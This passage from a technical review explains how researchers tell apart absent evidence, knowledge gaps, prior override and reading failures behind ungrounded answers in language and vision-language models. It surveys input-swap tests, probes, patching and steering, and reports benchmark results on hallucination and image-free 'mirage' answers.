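# Telling apart ignoring the input from not knowing the answer inside a model

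## Three reasons a model's answer may lack support

A language model can draw on two sources to answer a question. Its context is everything it receives for that answer, including the question, any retrieved passages, images and tool results. Its parametric knowledge, or memory, is whatever it can recall from training without help from the context. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have the same two sources. An answer is grounded when it causally depends on the evidence it is supposed to rest on, so that different evidence would have led to a different answer. Answers without that support are usually all called hallucinations, although they arise for different reasons and need different repairs.

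Suppose a user uploads a supply contract and asks how many days the buyer has to pay. The model answers 30, but the correct answer is 45.

The upload may have dropped the page with the payment clause. In that case the evidence is absent from the context, and the model's answer of 30 is a guess at what such contracts usually provide. Somebody has to supply the page, or the model has to report that it is missing; training the model on more contract law would not help.

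The model may instead receive the whole contract, but the payment clause only adopts a trade association's standard terms. Those terms are public and set a 45-day payment period. The user expects the model to recall them, but it cannot. Fetching the standard terms would close this knowledge gap, and further training might, but uploading the contract again would not. If neither fix is available, the model should admit that it does not know.

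In prior override, the context contains the answer, but the model gives the one it learned in training. For example, a clause sets a period of 45 days, but the model answers 30 because thirty-day clauses were common in its training data. Supplying more documents or facts will not help. The model has to give the context more weight when it produces the answer, whether through instructions, training or a direct intervention on its internal activity.

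The user sees "30 days" in all three cases.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) sorted errors by remedy in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*. For questions asked without documents, they drew five answers to each question from the model under test. If none was correct, they assumed the model did not know the answer, so only outside information or more training could help. If one to three were correct, they considered the model unsure and thought it might do better to abstain. If four or five were correct, they assumed it knew the answer and that an internal intervention might be enough to bring it out.

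Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested a similar division on three models of seven to nine billion parameters. They reasoned that pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction can bring out a fact only if the model has it. The push reduced errors by up to 22% on facts the models had and by less than 8% on facts they lacked. This difference supports the division, but most errors of both kinds remained. The push also reduced some errors on supposedly missing facts, which suggests that the line between known and unknown is blurred.

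These reasons are hard to tell apart partly because of how knowledge is measured. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if any rewording with the same meaning elicits it without a change to the model's parameters. This standard is looser than requiring four correct answers out of five to a single wording, so a fact could easily count as known under one standard and unknown under the other.

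### The possible situations

In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied systems that retrieve passages before answering, and sorted questions by whether the answer was in the model's memory, the retrieved passages, both or neither. They counted an answer as in memory if the model gave it correctly often enough without passages, and GPT-4o judged whether the passages contained or implied it. For Llama 2 7B on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering set, the answer was in both memory and the passages for 204 questions, in memory alone for 40, in the passages alone for 2,125 and in neither for 1,241.

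This scheme has no place for disagreement between the sources. Adding it gives five situations.

| Evidence in the context | Fact in memory | Relation | Supported response | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Known | Agreement | The shared answer | None visible, even if the model ignored the context |
| Present | Known | Conflict | The context's answer, if the task is to report the context | Prior override |
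| Present | Unknown | Only the context has an answer | The context's answer | Reading failure |
| Absent | Known | Only memory has an answer | Memory's answer if the task allows it; otherwise a statement that the context lacks it | An answer from memory presented as if it came from the document |
| Absent | Unknown | Neither has an answer | "I don't know" | Confabulation |

In the agreement row, a model that read the clause and a model that skipped it both answer correctly, so accuracy doesn't show whether the answer is grounded in the clause. Conflict is more informative, so researchers create it on purpose.

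Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, first asked models questions without documents and recorded each model's answer and the background it gave in support. They then gave that background back as evidence and kept only the stable answers, dropping cases in which the model changed its answer. Next, they gave the models evidence that contradicted those answers. When they only swapped names in a text, so that it described London as the American capital and the site of the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. When they had a model write a coherent passage supporting the false answer, the models mostly followed the passage. The rates for these 2023 models are out of date, but how often prior override appears still depends on how convincingly the conflicting text is written.

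An answer produced by prior override can also be true. The 2024 benchmarks of Simhi and colleagues include a doctored passage in which human cells have 2 chromosomes. A model that answers 46 is right about human cells, but the benchmark labels the answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. Whether this is a problem depends on the task. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides wants the figure in the contract, even if it is a misprint.

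A model's memory can also be false. Xie and colleagues kept wrong memories in their experiments because the model has stored those too, while Sun and colleagues would class the same questions as unknown. Here, a firm false memory belongs in the conflict row, because the model has its own answer, which differs from the one in the input.

A reading failure occurs when the context contains the answer and no memory competes with it, yet the model does not extract it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) produced this failure with arbitrary pairings in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. In a prompt, they assigned "apple" to one key, added filler text, assigned "banana" to another key, added more filler and asked for the first value. The model could not have learned the answer in training. With 1,024 tokens of filler (a token is a word or a piece of one), the small model Qwen2.5-3B got 0 of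 400 right. When they repeated the correct pairing at intervals up to the question, it got 399 right. Repeating the pairing requires knowing the answer beforehand, so it can diagnose the failure but not fix it in practice. The task is synthetic, but it shows that a model can fail to use its context even when no memory competes with it. A test that counts every departure from the document as prior override will wrongly include these failures.

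In the bottom row, the model should abstain. Sun and colleagues trained models to prefer "I don't know" even to the correct answer for such questions, reasoning that rewarding a lucky guess encourages guessing. A model that answers anyway is confabulating, which means giving a definite answer that neither the context nor its memory supports.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built test questions of this kind from additions to the video game Minecraft that were too recent for the document collection and, as far as the team could establish, for the models' training. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides (the answer is 4). Llama 3.3 70B, without documents, answered 8. Qwen3 32B, given documents that covered only older types of armor, answered that the item does not exist and so provides 0 points. Thakur and colleagues sensibly score that denial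 separately from an invented number, since a reader may take it for caution even though it has no more support than the answer of 8. Gemma 4 31B replied that the supplied text did not contain the answer.

### Input, model and process

Of the three reasons, evidence absent describes the input, and anyone can establish it by reading the contract, without running the model. A knowledge gap describes the model. It persists whatever document the user attaches, and testers can find it by asking the model questions with no document. Prior override describes what happens while a particular model processes a particular input, and establishing it requires comparing runs or examining the model's internals.

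A knowledge gap can occur together with either absent evidence or prior override. In the trade-association version of the contract, the model errs because the figure 45 is missing from the context and the model doesn't know it from training. If the context had included the figure, the gap would have been harmless. A gap accompanies prior override when the model never learned the true figure but learned a false one, and uses it instead of the one in the context. Absent evidence and prior override cannot occur together for the same fact, because the model cannot override evidence that is not there.

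Sorting errors into three exclusive categories would thus misdescribe many of them and mislead researchers looking for internal signals. If the facts missing from a dataset's documents are mostly obscure, a detector trained to detect missing evidence may respond to obscurity instead. Separating the two requires a crossed design, which independently varies whether the evidence is present and whether the model knows the fact.

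*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) already includes a version of this distinction. It collects 20 datasets containing questions that a model should decline and groups them into six scenarios. "Underspecified context" covers questions that lack key details in their context and would be answerable if those were added. "Answer unknown" covers questions with no documented, commonly agreed answer, which no amount of added detail from the user would make answerable. The other scenarios are false premises, subjective questions, unclear intent and stale information.

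In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), "underspecified context" means the same as absent evidence. The team created many of these cases by removing everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, and by removing the patient's details from the medical set MediQ. The paper describes "answer unknown" questions as ones nobody can answer at present. They differ from knowledge gaps, which belong to one model and may be gone in the next. The stale questions, whose answers may have changed since training, are closer to knowledge gaps.

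The models, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, behaved very differently on the two categories. They declined to answer nearly all the unanswerable questions in one set of known unknowns, but almost none of the MediQ questions whose patient information had been removed. In Tülu 3, a series of models released at successive stages of training, the stages after basic text prediction tended to raise abstention in most scenarios but lowered it for underspecified context.

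Separate internal mechanisms could produce this pattern, but so could the wording of the questions. A question about the distant future is easy to recognize as unanswerable, while a medical question that omits the patient's details looks much like any other medical question. The benchmark records only whether the model declined, so even a correct refusal doesn't show which kind of missing support prompted it.

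### How information moves through a model, and how researchers trace it

Deciding between such explanations means looking at the computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps one running vector at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

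$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after that layer.

The attention part consists of many attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to put on the other positions it can read from, then brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. This is how information moves between positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside each layer, transforms the information already at each position separately. Researchers have linked MLPs in particular to the recall of facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

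In the contract example, attention heads might carry "45" from the clause to the final position while MLPs add a tendency toward "30" learned in training, and the model sums both contributions. This picture is useful but oversimplified, since models often store and process the same information redundantly across many components.

In a common design for vision-language models, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. A connecting network then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The converted vectors occupy positions in the sequence beside the text, and attention heads can read from them as from any other position. Other designs keep the image vectors outside the text sequence and give the language model extra attention layers for reading them. A model may answer as if it had an image even when none is attached,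 and such an answer is called a mirage.

Researchers study these internal vectors, or activations, with four main tools. The first is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether the payment clause was in the context. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activation values. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing scores 0.5. A powerful enough probe can fit noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels.

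Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One could run the contract with "45 days" and a copy with "60 days", move the output of a single attention head from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer shifts toward 60. The effect of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

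where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the activation brought in from the other run, and $M$ is a score such as the margin between the two answers.

Ablation tests whether a behavior needs a component by setting the component's output to zero or to its average. If the behavior disappears, it needed the component. But the component may normally contribute to the behavior even if the behavior survives, because another component can compensate for the loss.

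Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ as the average activation over examples of a wanted behavior minus the average over examples of an unwanted one. A consistent change in the answers is evidence that the direction has causal influence, but it does not show that the model ordinarily produces the behavior this way, since steering may act through a mechanism the model would not otherwise use.

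### True, decodable and used

Discussions of what a model "knows" about its own situation often confuse three claims. For the missing payment clause, these are that the clause is missing, that this fact can be decoded from the model's activations, and that the model uses it when settling on an answer. Reading the input settles the first claim, and a probe tests the second. Testing the third requires an intervention such as patching, ablation or steering. The same three claims apply to a knowledge gap, except that the first is tested by questioning the model without documents.

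A probe can succeed by decoding something other than the property it was meant to find. For example, if the contracts without a payment page are all shorter than the others, a probe can separate them by length and appear to detect missing evidence.

Information can also be decodable from a model's activations without determining its answer. In the key-and-value task, Karim and colleagues looked at trials on which Qwen2.5-3B had chosen the wrong word, and trained a linear probe on the last layer to identify the right one. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe succeeded 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance, so the correct value was present in the last layer even though the model gave a different answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for models answering true-or-false questions. The study split the activations into small components and found that many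 of the components the probe relied on most were readouts with little influence on the answer.

A similar pattern appears in the text that models write before answering. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave reasoning models problems with a necessary premise missing. After reinforcement learning on such problems, a Qwen3 model's reasoning mentioned missing information in 77.8% of cases, but the model abstained in only 63.6%. In at least 14% of cases, then, it identified the problem in writing and still answered. These cases are hard to explain as a failure to notice the problem, although the evidence comes from written reasoning rather than activations.

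Conversely, a model can use activations from which a probe recovers little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined object counting in vision transformers, which are image models with the same general design as language models. In the middle layers, patching the positions that held the objects flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. So if a probe fails to detect that a clause is missing, the model may still be sensitive to its absence.

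## What can be learned by changing or removing the input

A tester who can only send a model questions and read its answers can still learn a lot about where those answers come from. In the supply contract example, the payment clause says 45 days, but the model answers 30. The tester first asks for the payment period several times without attaching the contract, to see whether the model gives a consistent answer without it. The tester then asks again with the contract attached, and once more with a copy in which only the payment period has been changed, to 60 days.

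| No contract | Clause says 45 | Clause changed to 60 | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers vary | 45 | 60 | The answer is grounded in the clause |
| 30 every time | 45 | 60 | The clause wins against a competing memory |
| 45 every time | 45 | 60 | Memory and clause agreed, and the model follows the clause when they differ |
| 45 every time | 45 | 45 | The correct answer came from memory |
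| 30 every time | 30 | 30 | Prior override |
| Answers vary | Wrong | Wrong | Reading failure |

The tester can also delete the figure. A model that reports it missing has detected its absence, while one that still answers 45 is probably using memory.

Some answers depend on several facts. If the contract only adopts a trade association's standard terms, the tester can ask separately which terms the contract adopts and what payment period those terms set. A wrong reply about the period those terms set points to a knowledge gap. If both replies are right but the model still gets the contract's payment period wrong, it had both facts but failed to combine them.

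The pattern in the prior override row is not conclusive, because a model that could not find the clause would also fall back on 30 and give the same answer in all three columns. Asking the model what number appears in the clause helps to distinguish this failure from prior override.

### Asking with and without the context

The with-and-without comparison is the cheapest, and van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, ran it on 400 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer appears in an accompanying paragraph. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question ten times with the paragraph and ten times without it. Van Buuren measured how widely the answers scattered by their entropy,

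$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the ten answers that gave answer $k$. Entropy is zero when all ten agree.

In 54 cases, which van Buuren calls memorized, the model was right every time with or without the paragraph. For example, when the question was which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50, its answer was the Denver Broncos either way. In 175 uncertain cases, the model was always right with the paragraph, but its answers varied without it. The uncertain cases are the best evidence of grounding, because the paragraph plainly supplied the answer.

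In the 41 biased cases, the model always answered correctly with the paragraph but kept repeating one wrong answer without it. This is the reverse of prior override, since the model followed the paragraph over its prior answer. The published example also shows a weakness of the test. When asked what AFC stands for without the paragraph, the model mostly answered "Asian Football Confederation", a real organization with those initials. Removing the paragraph had also removed the clue that the question was about American football.

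The three named groups all require a perfect score with the full paragraph, so the other 130 cases must be questions on which the model was marked wrong at least once even though the paragraph contained the answer. These include any prior overrides and reading failures, along with correct answers that the scoring rejected for their wording, and the comparison does not separate these kinds of case from one another.

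Agreement among sampled answers turned out to be a poor sign of knowledge. Van Buuren also gradually shortened the paragraphs. On the 148 questions that depended most on the paragraph, accuracy fell to 5%, but the most frequent answer still made up 52% of the samples on average.

Models often describe images they haven't been given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays to license plates, and sent them without the pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the team added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models.

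The descriptions read like real ones. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide that was not provided, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each giving anatomical details that were correct for the tissue it named. A reader could not tell from either reply alone that the slide was missing.

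Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six standard benchmarks, three medical and three general, and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. The four models tested (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 456 of 1,042 right without images (43.8%), against 61.5% with them. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both figures lowers the ratio from 71% to 57%.

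Much of this accuracy comes from clues in the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. So a high score on such a benchmark does not show whether a model used the images. The team says explicitly that it does not claim models never use them.

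Another result may be a sign of prior override. The team discarded every MicroVQA question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left 240. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on these, below the 20% expected from random choice. If the only problem were hard images, the score should be closer to 20%. The lower score would make sense if the model often kept the wrong answer that the text had suggested, although misleading options could have the same effect.

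### Changing the decisive detail

Removing only the key information is a more precise change than removing the whole context. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) paired each question with a passage that answers it and a minimally edited copy that lacks the key information. They told 39 models to answer only from the passage and otherwise to say "I don't know". Of these, 35 answered when the evidence was missing clearly more often than they abstained when it was present. Gemma 4 31B answered 23.0% of the questions whose key information was removed, and abstained on 7.5% of those it could have answered from the passage.

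Every model sometimes gave the true answer even though the edited passage no longer contained it. These answers probably came from memory, except for lucky guesses and answers based on clues left by the editing. In most model families, larger models gave such answers more often, as we would expect if they remember more.

If a test uses different questions for the answerable and unanswerable cases, a model could appear to notice missing evidence when it has only recognized the dataset. Keeping the question fixed helps avoid this. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to answer questions from one kind of source and abstain on questions from another, it learned to rely on the source. It then abstained on 61.7% of the answerable questions from the source on which it had been trained only to abstain.

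Part of the benchmark replaces the fact instead of deleting it. Gemma 4 31B answered 85.5% of questions correctly from passages that matched the real world, but only 42.1% of the same questions when the passages contradicted it. With the contradictory passages, it abstained on 13.3% of questions and gave an answer the passage did not support on about 45%, compared with about 6% for the original passages. Memory is the most likely cause, but the scoring does not separate answers from memory from other wrong answers. To establish prior override, a tester would have to check that the wrong answer is the one the model gives without any passage.

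A graded version of this test for images comes from Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*. Software locates the part of the image that the question asks about and blurs only that part. The Visual Sensitivity Index then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move:

$$\mathrm{VSI}(x,q;f) = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x,q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma,q)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $q$ the question, $x$ the original image and $x_\sigma$ the blurred one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. The index can therefore detect a shift too small to change the answer.

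Across six models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of samples scored below 0.05, meaning that blurring the part of the image that the question was about had almost no effect. When Zhang blurred the whole image for one of the models, only 6% of samples scored below 0.05. The models were responding to the image, but often not to the relevant part.

Confident errors are the worrying cases. Zhang shows six examples in which three models all answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence and an index below 0.01. The models denied that objects in plain view were there or misread colors, and blurring the evidence made no difference. A check based on the model's confidence would have missed the error in every example.

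Zhang tested whether the blur was too faint for the models to register, using linear probes on each model's image encoder and 83 samples with a low index. The probes correctly told blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, so the encoders did register the blur, even though the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. But detecting blur is easier than reading what was there before, so this doesn't show that the encoders had extracted the evidence itself.

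### When memory wins

How a tester sets up a conflict between the input and what the model learned in training strongly affects whether changing a detail in the input changes the answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagreed about how strongly models keep to what they learned because they tested three different situations. In one, the model is given a single document that contradicts what it learned. In another, it gives its own answer before receiving the document. In the third, the instructions specify which source to trust.

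The experiment paired each of 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, with a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Jeripity Venkata measured a fact's familiarity by monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer in the least-viewed and most-viewed thirds of the questions.

| Model | Document alone, obscure | Document alone, familiar | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, familiar |
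|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When the document appeared alone, a fact's familiarity made little difference to how often the models followed the document, except for Llama. Once the models had given their own answer, they followed the document less often as facts became more familiar. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%, although Jeripity Venkata treats the result for Gemini as only suggestive.

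Instructions had an even larger effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence still present, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time and DeepSeek 70.8%. The models again followed the false sentence less often when the fact was familiar than when it was obscure.

When the model answers first, the context contains both answers, and the model may simply be sticking to what it has already said. But a general preference for consistency would not by itself explain why familiar facts are harder to override, so memory probably contributes too.

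The trend with familiarity may partly reflect whether the model knows a fact at all, as well as how firmly it knows it. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so some of the "memories" that the document overrode were presumably guesses. In a single-turn version of the test, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and on 56.6% of those it had got right.

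Tests should reproduce the conditions of use, because a model could pass the edited-contract test with a fresh prompt and still answer 30 days if it had given that answer earlier in the conversation.

### Asking for the needed facts one at a time

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used separate questions to find errors that missing knowledge cannot explain. Their Scientist QA test contains 2,925 questions. Each describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In one illustration, the model has to decide whether a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The model is given only the two candidates' names and has to recall the facts about them.

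For every question, the team also asked two simpler ones without documents, to check whether the model knew how the decisive fact applied to each candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think briefly, answered both correctly for 76.34% of the questions, but still chose the wrong scientist on 18.99% of those. These errors made up 60.66% of its total, so most of its mistakes were on questions where it had shown that it knew the relevant facts.

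| Model and setting | Both facts right | Errors when both facts right | Errors otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 76.34% | 18.99% | 39.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 86.26% | 2.62% | 28.86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 59.52% | 34.46% | 41.30% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 85.54% | 7.91% | 34.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 97.13% | 2.01% | 19.05% |

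Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate warrants some caution. Knowledge clearly helps in every row, and longer thinking removed most of Claude's errors on facts it knew.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations from training that override the decisive fact. A simple preference for famous names doesn't fit their data, since the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The associations would have to be more specific, such as one between a person and a prize. The team could not check this directly because they had no access to the training data.

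When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. Supplying the facts therefore fixed errors that had a cause other than missing facts. This matters for any scheme that sorts errors by what fixes them, because a fix can work without showing what caused the error.

Scientist QA requires the model to recall facts that are not in the prompt, whereas *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests speech models on cases where the evidence is in the input. In one task, a child asks how to use a power drill. The request would be harmless from an adult, so the model has to recognize from the voice that the speaker is a child and send them to a grown-up. If it gives instructions instead, it may have missed the cue, noticed the cue without using it, or not known that a child needs a different answer.

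Two further tests on the same requests separate these explanations. The first is to ask the model directly whether the speaker is a child or an adult. The second is to add a written statement that the speaker is a child. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model did not use the cue only if it identifies the speaker as a child when asked, responds properly when given the written statement, and still fails on the audio alone. Failure on the direct question suggests that the model missed the cue, and failure even with the written statement suggests that it does not know how to respond.

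Gemini 3 Pro recognized the child's voice 83.1% of the time but responded appropriately to only 39.5% of the requests. With the written statement, this rose to 85.0%. The best of three text models, given the same statement, reached 92.5%, which leaves only 7.5 points for missing knowledge to explain. These figures are averages over many requests, while the rule applies to single failures. But if the percentages cover the same requests, the model must have recognized the voice, failed without the statement and succeeded with it on at least 28.6% of them.

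When an angry speaker asked about something dangerous, stating the anger in text raised Gemini 3 Pro's score only from 16.3% to 32.0%, while the best text model scored 88.8%. Gemini mostly seems not to have known that it should calm the speaker down first. Kimi-Audio, a weaker model, identified the child's voice only 1.3% of the time, so it appears to have missed the cue altogether.

The same rule would work for the contract, by asking the model what figure the clause contains and then stating that figure in the question. The direct question is the rule's weak point, because asking about the voice draws the model's attention to it, and a correct reply doesn't prove that the model had registered the voice while explaining the drill. Stating the cue in writing also changes two things at once, since it makes the cue more prominent and alters its form.

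### Where these tests mislead

An unchanged answer may be correct because both the model's memory and the input support it. If both memory and the clause give 45 days, removing either one leaves the answer the same. Images often contain redundant evidence too. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on images with the color removed or up to 75% of the area masked, and cautions that what remains can still justify a stable answer. In Zhang's study, low sensitivity did not reliably indicate error. For Qwen3-VL-8B on one benchmark, the least sensitive fifth of samples had an error rate of 10.5% and the most sensitive fifth had none, but on another benchmark the least sensitive fifth had the lower rate, 15% compared with 25%.

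A changed answer can also mislead, because models often vary when asked the same thing twice. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that choose driving actions from camera images actually use the images. To account for this variation, they repeated identical inputs before comparing different ones. One model changed its action in 77% of cases when a gray image replaced the real one, but also in 79% of cases when it received the same real image again, so the 77% is not evidence that it relied on the camera.

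Another model failed to give a usable answer on 54 of 144 blank frames, compared with 1 of 144 real ones. This difference alone made it seem to respond to the blank images. Among its usable answers, the choice of action did not depend on the image. Refusals and garbled replies therefore have to be counted separately from changed decisions.

Removing an image also changes the length and layout of the input sequence, and may signal that something is wrong. *Does More Retrieved Evidence Help Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Diffusion Language Models?* (2026) therefore replaces a page with a white image of the same size, which keeps the layout and removes the content. A white page is still an odd thing to ask about. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also tests a real image of the right kind that is not the one in question, such as another patient's scan. Its training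 method eliminated mirages on blank images, but some remained on these plausible wrong ones. A model that passes the blank-image test may therefore still describe the wrong patient's scan as if it were the right one.

Results without images also vary between benchmarks. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), removing the images reduced accuracy almost to chance, unlike in the study by Asadi and colleagues, but severely degrading them barely changed it. Testing only removal would have suggested that these models depended closely on what the images showed.

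The wording of the no-image question also affects scores. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were there, but the scores alone cannot establish that, and they did not examine the model's internals. Still, the result means that asking a model to guess can understate how much of a benchmark it can answer from the text alone.

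None of these tests directly reveals a mirage when an image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for mirages in a model's activations, but it has to label them by comparing answers with and without the image, so its labels have the problems described above.

De Curtò and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by mirroring the road instead of removing it. A mirrored frame looks as normal as the original, and the correct response is known in advance because left and right should swap. The best of the six models they tested most thoroughly swapped correctly in 13.4% of the cases where the test applied. An image-based program without a language model swapped correctly every time, so the images contained the necessary information. Changing 45 days to 60 has the same advantage over deleting the clause.

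One weakness of closed-book questions is that a model may fail one wording and succeed with another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the preceding article text, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. It counted the fact as known only if the model could answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played their first gig, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

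GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without thinking first, they failed the stricter test on 25% to 33% of them. Across the models, thinking before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly. The gap between popular and obscure facts was small for encoding but often above 25 points for recall. Many errors on obscure facts therefore look like missing knowledge but are failures of recall.

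The lead-in text may help the model guess the answer as well as recall it, since a hundred words about a band narrow the possible answers. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess from the surrounding text and turned off thinking for this part of the test. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even so, one failed closed-book question is weak evidence of a knowledge gap. Before concluding that a model never learned the association's 45-day term, a tester should reword the question, allow the model to think, and give it the text just before the figure in the standard terms.

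## Probes for a missing passage and for a missing fact in text models

Input-swapping tests have to run the same question several times. A probe of the model's activations might get the same information from a single run, before the model answers. It could detect that the payment clause is missing from the contract, or that the model never learned the trade association's standard term. Researchers have mostly looked for these two signals separately. They study missing passages by giving a model texts with and without the answer, and missing facts by asking questions without any text.

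### A direction for a missing passage

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a single direction in a model's activations that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Each input held a passage, a question and an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. They recorded activations at every layer $\ell$ and at each position $p$ between the end of the question and the start of the reply. They then subtracted the average over $N$ answerable inputs from the average over $M$ unanswerable ones:

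$$v_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h^{(j)}_{\ell,p} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{(i)}_{\ell,p}.$$

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and position. To choose among them, the team added each candidate to the activations on a separate set of questions and measured how likely the model then was to begin its reply with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The strongest candidates came from layers near the middle of the models. To score a new input, they projected its activations $h^*$ onto the chosen direction, scaled to length one:

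$$\phi = \langle h^*, \hat v^* \rangle.$$

Inputs scoring above a threshold count as unanswerable.

The team used four datasets. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that look answerable from a Wikipedia passage but are not. MuSiQue questions need facts from several paragraphs. The unanswerable versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue replace a needed paragraph with a similar one that lacks the answer. RepLiQA consists of human-written documents whose content does not appear on the web, so a model cannot answer questions about them from memory.

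When the direction came from the same dataset as the test questions, its average F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 83.7% on Llama 3 8B and 82.4% on Gemma 3 12B. A logistic regression classifier of the kind Slobodkin and colleagues used in 2023 did slightly better, at 86.5% and 87.8%. But on datasets it was not trained on, the classifier caught 30.2% fewer of the unanswerable questions on average, while the direction caught 7.4% fewer. Resetting the threshold for each new dataset brought the direction's F1 to within 2.6% of that of a direction derived from that dataset. The direction therefore transfers well, but a user still needs some labeled examples to set the threshold.

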